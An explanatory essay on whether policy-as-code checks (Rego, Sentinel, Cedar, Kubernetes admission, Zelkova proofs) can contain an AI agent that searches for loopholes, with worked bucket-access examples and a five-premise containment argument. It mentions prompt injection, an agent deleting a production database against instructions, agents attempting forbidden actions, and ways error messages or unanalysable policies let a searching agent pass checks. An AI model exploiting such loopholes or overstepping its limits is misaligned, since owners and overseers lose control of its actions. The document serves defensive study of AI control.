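# Can declarative policy checks contain an agent that searches for loopholes in them?

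## What declarative policy checks are and where they act

A declarative policy check automatically compares an action that a person or program attempts on a computer system with a set of written rules. The rules are declarative because they state what may and may not happen, without saying how to bring it about. Organisations use these checks mostly in cloud computing, where one wrong setting can expose a database or run up a large bill. Engineers call the practice policy-as-code because they write the rules in a machine-readable language. A program called a policy engine evaluates a request or configuration against the rules and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point is the place where the action is held until the engine returns its decision.

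These tools were developed for human engineers, who make mistakes and take shortcuts but seldom submit fifty versions of a file to find out which one gets through. An AI agent can do that with little effort. When an agent keeps trying variants, whether a rule still prevents what its owner wanted to prevent depends first on what the check examines and when.

### One change, from file to running bucket

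Cloud providers rent out servers, networks and storage, which customers can order through a web console. With infrastructure as code, customers instead write files that describe the servers, networks, storage and permissions a tool should create. The dominant tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,975 proposed changes to infrastructure code on the code-hosting site GitHub for *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, and 291,804 of them involved Terraform. The user describes the desired end state, and Terraform works out the steps to reach it. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* divides the work into three stages, called write, plan and apply.

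Take a company with the rule "no storage bucket may be readable by the public". A bucket is a container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon's S3. Somewhere in the company's Terraform files stands this:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket_acl" "reports" {
  bucket = "quarterly-reports"
  acl    = "private"
}
```

The `acl` (access control list) line sets who may read the bucket. An engineer changes `private` to `public-read`, perhaps so that a colleague at another firm can open a report, and submits the file. Terraform compares the file with its state file, a record of the existing infrastructure, and produces a plan, which lists what it would create, update or destroy. Here the plan has one entry, showing the old and new values, and the bucket itself has not yet changed.

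The policy check comes at this point, after the plan and before the apply, as HashiCorp's *Policy as code, explained* describes. The policy engine receives the plan as structured data. One common engine is Open Policy Agent (OPA), and its language is Rego. In Rego the company's rule might look like this:

```
package buckets

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_acl"
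  rc.change.after.acl == "public-read"
  msg := "a storage bucket would be readable by the public"
}
```

Under this rule, the engine goes through the planned changes and records a denial if any of them would leave an access list set to `public-read`. It finds one such change. Depending on how the company has configured the check, the engineer now gets a warning, waits for an administrator or has to change the file. If the check had passed, Terraform would have gone on to the apply stage and called Amazon's API to change the live bucket.

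The English sentence is the intended rule, which covers every way a stranger might read a bucket. Only the written rule, the Rego, is ever run, and it covers just one value of one setting.

HashiCorp's own policy language, Sentinel, does the same job in Terraform runs. Its introductory example requires every virtual server to have a name tag and to be one of three small sizes. The core of the size rule is `instance.change.after.instance_type in allowed_types`. According to HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks*, both languages check a static snapshot of the plan when they run on its hosted service. Some values are missing from that snapshot because the cloud provider assigns them only when it creates the resource. A newer framework, which HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy* announced in public beta in July 2026, can also run rules after the apply stage, when those values exist, but by then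 the infrastructure has changed. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* says a team member must then resolve the violation by hand and redeploy, so for these values the check detects a breach but does not prevent it.

### Checks on live requests

A Terraform check happens once per proposed change. Other enforcement points sit inside running systems and decide request by request.

Kubernetes is one such system. It runs containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need, across a group of machines called a cluster. Every change to the cluster goes through a central server, which first checks who is making the request and whether that user is allowed to make that kind of request. Admission control then inspects the request's content one last time before the server stores the new object. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this happens in two phases. Mutating controllers run first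 and may alter the object, for instance by filling in defaults, and validating controllers run second. If any controller in either phase rejects the request, the whole request fails and the user gets an error.

OPA works here too, through an add-on called Gatekeeper. Chainguard's *Kubernetes policy enforcement with OPA Gatekeeper* describes a rule that admits container images only from Chainguard's own registry. When a test request asks for an image from elsewhere, Gatekeeper rejects it with a message that names the rule and the offending image and lists the images that would have passed. This helps a human engineer fix the request, but it also gives an agent a hint about what to submit next. Simpler rules need no add-on. Since version 1.30, Kubernetes has had a stable built-in form, described in its *Validating Admission Policy*, in which administrators write conditions in a small expression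 language.

Admission control is designed to check requests that create, change or delete objects in a cluster, but not requests to read them. A company that wants to control who reads an object has to do so in the earlier permission step.

The newest enforcement point is between AI agents and their tools. An AI agent is a language model that receives a task, then repeatedly chooses an action and gets the result. The model only produces text, but a surrounding program turns some of that text into tool calls, such as "refund this order" or "create this bucket", that change things in the world. A tool gateway intercepts these calls before they reach the tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway with a feature called Policy, generally available since 3 March 2026, that evaluates each call against written rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)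 stresses that the rules operate outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent.

Rules for this gateway use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS built for deciding who may do what. For an imagined bucket-creating tool, a Cedar rule might read:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CreateBucket",
  resource
)
when { context.input.access == "private" };
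```

A call from any caller may go through if its `access` argument is "private". Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory, so the engine decides quickly and always gives identical requests the same answer. A rule can use two kinds of data. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates them with a shop that gives bulk discounts to its best customers. The customer's status comes from an identity token that the language model cannot alter. The order size comes from the model's own tool call, and the engine can only check whether the stated number is acceptable.

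Because a Cedar rule has no memory of earlier calls, it can block a single call but cannot express "no more than three of these an hour" or "only after someone has approved". In the summer of 2026 AWS released a second language, Dogwood, for rules about the sequence of earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that rule sets using the new conditions lose the mathematical analysis that Cedar supports.

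A check before deployment and a decision at run time therefore use different information. The plan check uses the whole proposed configuration and can compare one resource with another, although in Rego and Sentinel the policy's author must write out such comparisons by hand. After the apply stage, it does not run again until someone submits another change. The gateway decides on every call, using the real caller and the real arguments, but it can consider only that call unless its rules can refer to earlier ones. In the bucket example, the company cares about whether a stranger can read a report. Amazon's storage service decides that from the bucket's settings at that moment. The plan check and the gateway act only on the steps that lead to those settings.

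### Forbidden lists and default deny

The Rego rule above specifies something forbidden, and any plan that triggers no denial passes. Cedar instead uses default deny. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine allows a request only when a permit applies and no forbid overrides it. A gateway with a policy engine attached blocks every call until somebody writes a rule that allows it.

The difference matters most for cases nobody anticipated. Suppose the storage service added an access level with a different name that also let strangers read. The Rego rule would allow it because the value is not `public-read`, while the Cedar rule would refuse it because the value is not `private`. When a default-deny policy omits something, a colleague whose work has stopped usually complains, but an omission from a forbidden list produces no signal.

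However, default deny offers little protection if its permits are too broad. One of AWS's examples permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. An allow-list can also check too little. Chainguard's registry rule, for example, restricts only where an image comes from. Kubernetes admits any request that no controller rejects, so under that rule alone, a container from the approved registry is admitted whatever its other settings.

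### Three kinds of check

People use "policy check" for tools that establish very different things.

Scanners look for known bad patterns in configuration files. Researchers call these patterns "smells", and Barrak and colleagues cite earlier work on hard-coded passwords and unrestricted network access, along with a scanner called GLITCH that covers several infrastructure languages. They built a detector for six patterns of waste and poor organisation, such as very large servers or too many resources in one file. They checked a sample of its findings by hand and confirmed between 86% and 100% for each pattern. This measures how often the detector raised false alarms but not how many instances it missed, which is what matters to anyone relying on a scanner to keep something out.

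A policy engine evaluates one plan or request at a time, and its answer is exact with respect to the written rule. That answer gives no information about the next case. The engine also doesn't make a rule more thorough than its author wrote it. The Rego rule above, for example, does little more than apply a scanner's pattern to a plan.

Automated reasoning can check rules against every possible request. A program translates the rules into a mathematical formula, and a solver determines whether any request could produce a given result. AWS applies this to Cedar rules when administrators write or attach them. In one of its examples, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. This narrows the exception and so widens what the rule permits, although the edit looks like a tightening. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.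 Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions over every possible request and reports that the new one is more permissive. AWS argues, correctly, that pattern matching cannot find errors of this sort. Whether two conditions overlap or together cover every case depends on what they mean, and rules written differently can mean the same thing.

For the bucket, a scanner would look for the text `public-read` in the files. A policy engine would check whether this particular plan sets that value. Automated reasoning could check whether the bucket's access settings would grant any request from an outsider, which is much closer to the intended rule.

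### Agents as authors

AI agents now write a good deal of the material that these checks examine. Barrak and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for infrastructure changes opened between January 2025 and May 2026, and identified agents' work by traces such as an agent's account or a "generated with" line in the change history. Before May 2025 they found fewer than 100 agent-written changes a month. In May 2026 they found 8,057, out of roughly 35,400 changes in total. The true number is probably higher, since they counted agents' work without such a trace as human. Developers submitted most of the agent-written changes under their own names. These changes had a median of 302 changed lines, compared with 247 where the agent's involvement was open and 71 for changes written by humans.

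Apart from their size, the agents' changes looked much like the humans'. In 2,645 matched pairs of Terraform changes from the same repositories, 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the humans' introduced at least one of the six wasteful patterns. None of those patterns concerned security, and the agents were presumably trying to get a job done, under no special pressure to satisfy the detector. The result is reassuring about agents as everyday authors, but it is weak evidence about an agent whose success depends on passing the check.

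That dependence is becoming part of normal practice. HashiCorp describes agents that write Terraform, open changes, trigger runs, read the results and try again at machine speed, with a policy check between plan and apply on every run. An agent is a searching author if it tries variants and keeps those that pass, whatever its motives. This search takes three forms.

The mildest case is repair after feedback. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, gave language models 186 Terraform tasks and checked each answer with Terraform's own validation, then a plan, then a set of Rego rules. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed all three on 70.4% of tasks at the first attempt when it could look up documentation. With the error messages and up to three retries, it passed on 84.4%. When Jouini also put the text of the Rego rules into the prompt,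 the figure rose to 93.0%. Much of that last gain came from rules that required particular internal names for resources, which the task descriptions had not mentioned. In those cases the model had already built working infrastructure, and seeing the rules let it supply the required names. Commercial and research systems now include this feedback loop by design. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025), for example, describes a system that responds to each failure from its validators, which include OPA, by making a small edit and submitting the result again.

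When an agent is trained against the check, the verdicts shape the agent before it starts the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) does this outside cloud computing, training a small language model on rewards from the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Jouini tried a lighter version that leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instructions. Using 80 trial runs scored by the checks, this raised a small model's pass rate from 45.7% to 53.2%.

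People who worry about agents finding loopholes usually have deliberate search in mind. The agent pursues an outcome that the rule blocks, and looks for a version that the check will pass. It need not be malicious. If an agent is told to get the quarterly reports to a partner firm by noon and `public-read` fails the check, it has a reason to look for another setting that opens the bucket. Such a setting would be a loophole, because it would satisfy the written rule while defeating its purpose. Repair and training can produce the same setting without that aim, because both keep whatever passes the check, whether or not it respects the rule's purpose.

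## The argument that a check outside the agent can contain it

An agent that keeps whatever passes the checks will probably end up keeping any loophole within its reach. The argument for still relying on policy checks is that their owner can leave no loopholes. Containment, in this strict sense, means that the agent cannot bring about any outcome in a specified set, whatever it tries. For the company with the quarterly reports, the set might contain only one outcome, a stranger reading a report.

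### Authorising calls outside the model

In May 2026, AWS made the case for its tool gateway by arguing that security engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. Nobody can predict a language model's output with certainty. The model also receives commands and data as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart, so someone who plants instructions in a web page the agent reads may be able to redirect it, an attack called prompt injection. But the model can act only through tool calls, and AWS wants each call to be allowed or blocked at a point the model cannot bypass. The agent may otherwise work as it likes.

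AWS compares a single gateway with other places a company could put its controls. Prompts and training fail when the model makes a mistake or a prompt injection succeeds. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they are hard to audit when the rules are spread across many tools. A fixed workflow removes the flexibility that made the agent useful, and people tire of approving every step. The gateway avoids these drawbacks if its policies are easier to reason about than the agent, but it governs only the calls that go through it.

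Many companies still put their rules in the prompt. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Better wording would not have solved the problem because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains, a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that text can override it. Baracaldo recommends hard access controls wherever the policy is precise enough. No deterministic check exists for less precise policies, such as a ban on flattering the user, so the containment argument applies only to outcomes that somebody can define exactly.

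### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to the US Air Force, which around 1970 wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, addressed the harder problem of a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program.

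The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a user's program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether that user has permission for that type of use. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it every time. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

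Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

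Specialist "tiger teams" had tried to break into several systems, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill. Likewise, if an AI agent searches a policy check for loopholes for a week and finds none, the check's security is still unknown.

Anderson's three requirements apply to the mechanism and don't specify the rules it enforces. The Air Force already had a system of clearances and classifications that determined who could see what. The panel also assumed that the computer had identified each user correctly, that physical security protected the equipment and that the hardware worked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the design to AI agents. Its monitor inspects tool calls and messages between agents, and its rules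 can refer to the events that led to an action, including which approvals preceded it.

### Five premises

Anderson's requirements, the rules and the background assumptions together give an argument with five premises, stated below with the bucket as the example.

1. Every action that matters passes the check. Nobody can open the bucket except through a change that the policy engine has examined.
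2. The agent cannot change the check or its rules. It has no permission to edit the Rego file, switch off the engine or grant itself an exception.
3. The check decides as its rules say. If the rules deny a plan, the engine returns deny.
4. The rules forbid everything that matters. They permit no change, and no series of changes, that would let a stranger read a report.
5. The system behaves as the check assumes. When the settings say that the bucket is private, Amazon's storage service really does turn strangers away.

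Suppose that all five premises are true and that some series of the agent's actions still lets a stranger in. By premise 1, the check examined every action in the series, and by premise 2, it was still the check that the owner had installed. By premise 3, the rules permit the series. By premise 4, the series keeps strangers out according to the check's model of the storage service, and by premise 5, that model is accurate. So no stranger got in, which contradicts the assumption that one did.

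Let *R* be the set of action series that the rules permit and *B* the set of outcomes to prevent. Let *m*(*s*) be the outcome that the check's model predicts for a series *s*, and *w*(*s*) the real outcome. Premises 1 to 3 imply that every series the agent can carry out is in *R*. Premise 4 is that *m*(*s*) is outside *B* for every *s* in *R*. Premise 5 is that the model misses no bad outcome, so *w*(*s*) is outside *B* whenever *m*(*s*) is. Hence *w*(*s*) is outside *B* for every series the agent can carry out.

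The argument does not depend on how intelligent the agent is. Premise 4 covers all permitted series, including those that no person would think of, so a cleverer agent only has more harmless ones to choose from. This makes the argument attractive to anyone who doubts that they can predict an agent's bad behaviour or train it away. But the argument fails if even one permitted series leads to a forbidden outcome. Human engineers may go years without stumbling on that series, which is little evidence that an agent searching for loopholes would miss it too.

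Each premise is a factual claim about a particular installation. Engineers have come closest to establishing premise 3. Cedar has a formally verified evaluation algorithm, and *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in which the verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor. The same paper identifies a weakness in premise 5. Earlier monitors assume that agents act through structured calls with known meanings, but an agent that types commands into a terminal can do many things that are hard to infer from the text of the command.

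### What gates do for agents that are not searching

Deterministic checks measurably help agents that simply make mistakes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that alter bookings. The tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

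Reddy and colleagues placed four small programs, which they call gates, between the agent and the tools. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. The other three check baggage changes, block any change in the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. A gate decides using only the proposed call and the current state of the system. If it blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

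| Agent and tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 50 airline tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same tasks, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| First test, the 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| First test, the 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 airline tasks, 5 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail tasks whose tools already refuse forbidden calls | 62.5% | 57.8% |

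The improvement came mostly on tasks where a gate fired, as expected if the gates caused it. Chance could explain both the small rise on tasks where no gate fired and the fall on the retail tasks, where the gates had little to add. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, also attempted forbidden changes, and a gate stopped it in 43 of 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment and treat its result as suggestive.

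The benefit of a check outside the model is especially clear in one task, where the customer tells a false story to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agents tested handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and without them in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate decides from the booking record, so the story has no effect on it.

A rule written as a gate can still be a bad rule. In an audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, and almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. An agent can also fail its task after a correct refusal. In one case, the agent was repeatedly blocked by the same gate and failed all five times.

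This is good evidence that gates catch honest mistakes, though only in a single domain and on the tasks for which the gates were written. It is weak evidence for containment, because the agents were not trying to get past the gates. If a gate crashed, the system let the call through. This avoids needless refusals in an experiment on mistakes, but a system meant to contain an agent has to refuse the call. Reddy and colleagues note that part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates return. Those reasons, like Gatekeeper's error messages, would also help an agent that searches for loopholes.

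### Does every finite rulebook have a loophole?

A common objection is that no set of rules can contain a sufficiently capable agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes an earlier warning by Shavit and colleagues that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents grow more sophisticated, since an agent may find ways to bring about the disallowed actions. In its general form, the objection is that a rulebook is finite but the ways to cause a given harm are unlimited, so the rulebook must miss some of them, and a good enough searcher will find one. If this were right, premise 4 would be false of every rulebook.

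A finite rulebook can cover an unlimited number of actions. The one-line rulebook "deny everything" covers every action, including those that nobody has imagined, and it has no loophole because it permits nothing. Less drastic rules, such as the Cedar rule that admits only "private" buckets, can also cover unlimited cases.

The objection therefore also has to assume that the rules leave room for useful work. Even then there may be no loophole, because the check may be able to separate all the useful actions from the harmful ones. A check decides on the basis of a description, such as the name of a tool and its arguments. If a useful action and a harmful one have the same description, every possible rule treats them alike, and the owner has to block both or allow both. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI agents, argues that this choice often arises when a check is limited to yes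 or no. Whether an action is legitimate can depend on where its data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody specified in advance.

Suppose the agent wants to email a quarterly report to an outside firm. The call contains the address but does not show whether the firm is a partner. The company can permit only a list of approved addresses, but the check will then refuse each new partner until someone adds it. With more information, a check can refuse fewer legitimate calls. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, compares the values in a call with a physical model of the equipment. This catches calls that a check on the data's origin would let through. *Kairos* can defer its decision and keep a change in a staging area in the meantime. A message to an outside party has to be held back until the decision is made, since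 nobody can undo it once it is sent.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must approve AI-written programs before they run, under rules such as never opening a safe. No method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do a given thing, so a rulebook that approves only safe programs must also reject some safe ones. This theorem resembles the objection, but it implies that some useful work is lost, and no unsafe program need get through. It also concerns programs in general. A tool call with a few arguments is far simpler, and a check can answer many questions about it exactly.

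The objection still identifies a trade-off between preventing a harm and permitting useful actions, which varies with the harm. A company that never shares its reports can forbid all outside access and lose nothing, but one that shares them daily with a changing set of partners has to permit actions that look much like the leak it wants to prevent. This makes premise 4 harder to satisfy.

### Guarantees about a model and guarantees about the world

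*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes a similar argument about AI in general. It proposes letting an AI act only through a verifier that must approve its output. The verifier uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. It must prove that the specification holds in the model, or at least bound the probability that it fails. Of the five premises, premise 3 corresponds to a correct verifier, premise 4 to an adequate specification and premise 5 to an accurate world model.

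This is demanding, according to the proposal itself. People often replace a vague idea such as harm with something easier to measure. The substitute may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once an AI optimises for the substitute. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate to withstand a strong optimiser.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a plan of *n* steps that the verifier has proved safe within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. With a searching agent, ε also has to hold for the steps the agent selects, which may be the ones where the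 model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, answered that proofs are about symbols, and that there is no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world from which to prove things. The main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions to programming failures, so flawless software would leave the other four fifths. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data to model a human body's response to a new virus, or easily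 confirm that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that it addressed the most ambitious claims and skipped the narrower ones. The objection has some force, since Dalrymple and colleagues do list modest goals, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Cloud policy checks are similarly modest. The system they model is itself largely software, built to documented rules, so the difficulty of simulating a human body doesn't apply. Dickson's worry about matching the proof to the machine still applies, because a proof about a configuration file protects a storage bucket only if the bucket is running with that configuration.

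*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes the related criticism that splitting the task into a world model, a specification and a verifier moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, prefers asking directly what could go wrong and why, but supports verification as one method among several.

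Dalrymple went on to direct a programme based on the proposal at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In late 2025 the programme changed course because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records Dalrymple's view that an AI in training would find it much harder to trick a proof checker than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. This is an advantage against an AI that searches for loopholes, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen specification, which the AI can satisfy with a valid proof.

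By May 2026 Ammann, the programme's new director, had given up some of its original ambition. Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards verification tools and cybersecurity. Formal verification has an encouraging record in cybersecurity. The seL4 microkernel, a formally verified operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. By Anderson's reasoning, the failed attacks alone would prove little, but they are consistent with a formal proof. As AI makes such proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects that what people must trust will mostly be the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they will have to audit carefully.

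## What an automated proof about a configuration establishes

Anyone who relies on a policy check to contain an agent needs a claim about every request, including those nobody has thought of. Tests cannot support such a claim, but a program can prove it for some kinds of configuration. The best-known such program is Zelkova, which AWS built to analyse access policies, the documents in which its customers specify who may do what to a bucket, a message queue or another resource. By 2018, AWS was running Zelkova many millions of times a day.

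### Soundness and completeness

A checker of this kind takes a configuration and a property, such as "only members of the organisation can read the reports". It also needs a mathematical model of how the cloud system interprets the configuration. The checker is sound if the property holds in the model whenever the checker reports that it does. It is complete if, whenever the property holds in the model, the checker reports that it does.

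Containment depends on the checker being sound, because an unsound checker can miss violations. An incomplete checker can raise false alarms, and too many of them would make it useless in practice.

Both terms are relative to a particular model and property. A proof that outsiders cannot read the reports is no evidence about whether they can delete them. The proof also covers only the features of the storage service that the model includes.

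### From policy to formula

An AWS access policy is a list of statements. Each one allows or denies certain callers certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions such as a range of network addresses. AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), describe how Zelkova turns this into logic. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the "allow" statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are the "deny" statements, the policy becomes the formula

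P = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The variables are the parts of a request: the caller, the action, the resource and any details that the conditions mention. P is true for exactly those requests that the policy grants.

Each statement becomes a set of comparisons on these variables. The pattern `quarterly-reports/*` becomes the condition that the resource's name starts with `quarterly-reports/`. An address range becomes a comparison of bits, so `11.22.33.0/24` covers every address whose first 24 bits match those of `11.22.33.0`. Another variable records whether the request contains a given detail, because some conditions treat a missing value differently from a wrong one.

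The user writes the requirement in the same policy language, as a policy that grants every acceptable request and no others. Zelkova turns this into a second formula, Q. It then passes P ∧ ¬Q to several SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula about data such as numbers and strings. Such values would describe a counterexample, a request that the policy grants but the requirement excludes. If no such request exists, the whole policy meets the requirement.

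### The reports bucket again

Suppose that the company with the quarterly reports now controls its bucket with an access policy. In simplified notation, the policy has two statements:

```
allow  anyone  read  quarterly-reports/*  if organisation = "example-co"
allow  anyone  read  quarterly-reports/*  if address in 203.0.113.0/24
```

The address range belongs to the company's office network. Somebody added the second statement so a lobby screen could show the latest figures without logging in. The requirement is "members only".

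Let R mean that the request is to read a file in this bucket, M that the caller is a member of the organisation, and I that the request comes from an internal address. The policy is then

P = R ∧ (M ∨ I)

The requirement restricts only reads of the reports, so it accepts any other request:

Q = ¬R ∨ M

The solver needs a request that makes P true and Q false. Q is false only when R is true and M is false, so P ∧ ¬Q simplifies to

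R ∧ I ∧ ¬M

For a request to read a report, there are four cases:

| Caller is a member | Address is internal | Policy grants the read | Requirement accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| No | No | No | No |

The solver finds the third case and fills in concrete values, for example a caller with no organisation who reads `quarterly-reports/q3.pdf` from 203.0.113.57. That could be a visitor on the office wifi. (The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only the verdict, and Backes and colleagues planned to show users the offending request as well.)

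The company can correct the policy by deleting the second statement, which leaves P₁ = R ∧ M. The solver then checks R ∧ M ∧ ¬M, which requires a caller who both is and is not a member. No request can satisfy this, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. The contradiction doesn't depend on the address or the file name, so the solver did not have to try the roughly four billion possible addresses or the endless possible file names.

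The company could instead merge the two statements into one that requires both membership and an internal address, P₂ = R ∧ M ∧ I. This policy also passes, but members can no longer read the reports from home. The check does not detect this because Q is only an upper bound on access, so even a policy that granted nothing would pass. To make sure members keep their access, the company also needs a lower bound. It can ask the solver for a member's read request that the policy refuses, and for P₂ the solver would return a request from an outside address. Zelkova supports both kinds of bound.

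### Why the author does not matter

The formula describes the policy, not who wrote it or why. If an agent submits ten thousand versions, Zelkova analyses each one separately, and each proof covers every possible request under that version. Any version that passes is therefore "members only" in the model, however many the agent tries. The search may lead the agent to long, peculiar policies that no human reviewer could follow, but a proof about one of them means the same as a proof about a two-line policy.

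A test suite gives no such assurance. The policy may handle a hundred of the company's sample requests correctly and still wrongly allow the next one. An agent that keeps any policy that passes the tests may settle on one that fails only for requests outside the sample. Backes and colleagues report that some customers tried to list every possible request instead and soon found this unmanageable. An earlier research tool was also unsound because it searched for violations only up to a fixed size and could miss larger ones.

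Other AWS customers wrote scanners that looked for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a resource to everyone. These scanners are unsound because they don't fully account for what the policy language means. Backes and colleagues give the example of two policies for a message queue. Both use a wildcard to allow any sender, with a condition that the message come from one named source. The only difference is that one policy puts the prefix `ForAllValues` before the comparison, which makes the condition true if the request names no source. As a result, that policy lets anyone send messages to the queue, while the other does not. Zelkova classifies both correctly, but a scanner that only checked for a condition next to the wildcard would pass both.

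Asking a language model to review the policy is not a substitute either. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) had models predict whether real AWS policies would allow or deny particular requests. Each policy came with ten requests that it allowed and ten that it denied, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models explained the policies fluently and consistently but scored only between 59% and 68%. The best was Grok 3, which is now an old model, and current models may do much better. But even a reviewer that is right 99% of the time makes some mistakes, which an agent searching for loopholes could find.

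The proof depends on the solver being correct. Zelkova runs its solvers in parallel and accepts the first answer, so one faulty solver could produce a false proof. An agent that submits thousands of unusual policies is more likely to trigger such a fault than an engineer who submits a few. A proof also doesn't make up for a badly chosen requirement or for facts missing from the model.

### When the solver has no answer

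Zelkova sometimes returns "unknown" instead of a proof or a counterexample, either because its solvers run out of time or because the policy contains something it cannot translate. Wildcards make its task PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But most real policies are easy to check, and Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds.

Some questions that look simple are hard for solvers. Backes and colleagues asked whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern requires everything the second does plus one more "b", but the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 both failed to answer. AWS wrote its own solver for such patterns. In a million randomly chosen checks where a satisfying request existed, it was the fastest of the three only 525 times, but in those cases the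 other two would often never have finished. These rare cases matter because a request that satisfies P ∧ ¬Q is a violation.

Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023), in *CloudSec*, found similar "performance cliffs" in tiny sets of rules. Z3 hung when it had to prove that a rule for paths starting with `/sys1` permits no more than a rule for all paths starting with `/`, but another solver, cvc5, completed the proof. With another pair of policies, with five rules in total, Z3 succeeded and cvc5 hung. Stubbs and colleagues also analysed more than 3,000 policies from a project on Tapis, a platform for research computing, and proved that only users with one particular role could read or write a protected data directory. Their program had to use both solvers because each failed to find some proofs of this kind.

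An organisation therefore has to decide what its check does when the solver returns "unknown". Rejecting the configuration preserves the guarantee, but some harmless configurations will then have to wait for human review or a simpler rewrite. If the check accepts the configuration instead, the guarantee is lost, and an agent that keeps whatever passes could end up with a policy the solver was unable to analyse, even if it never aimed for one.

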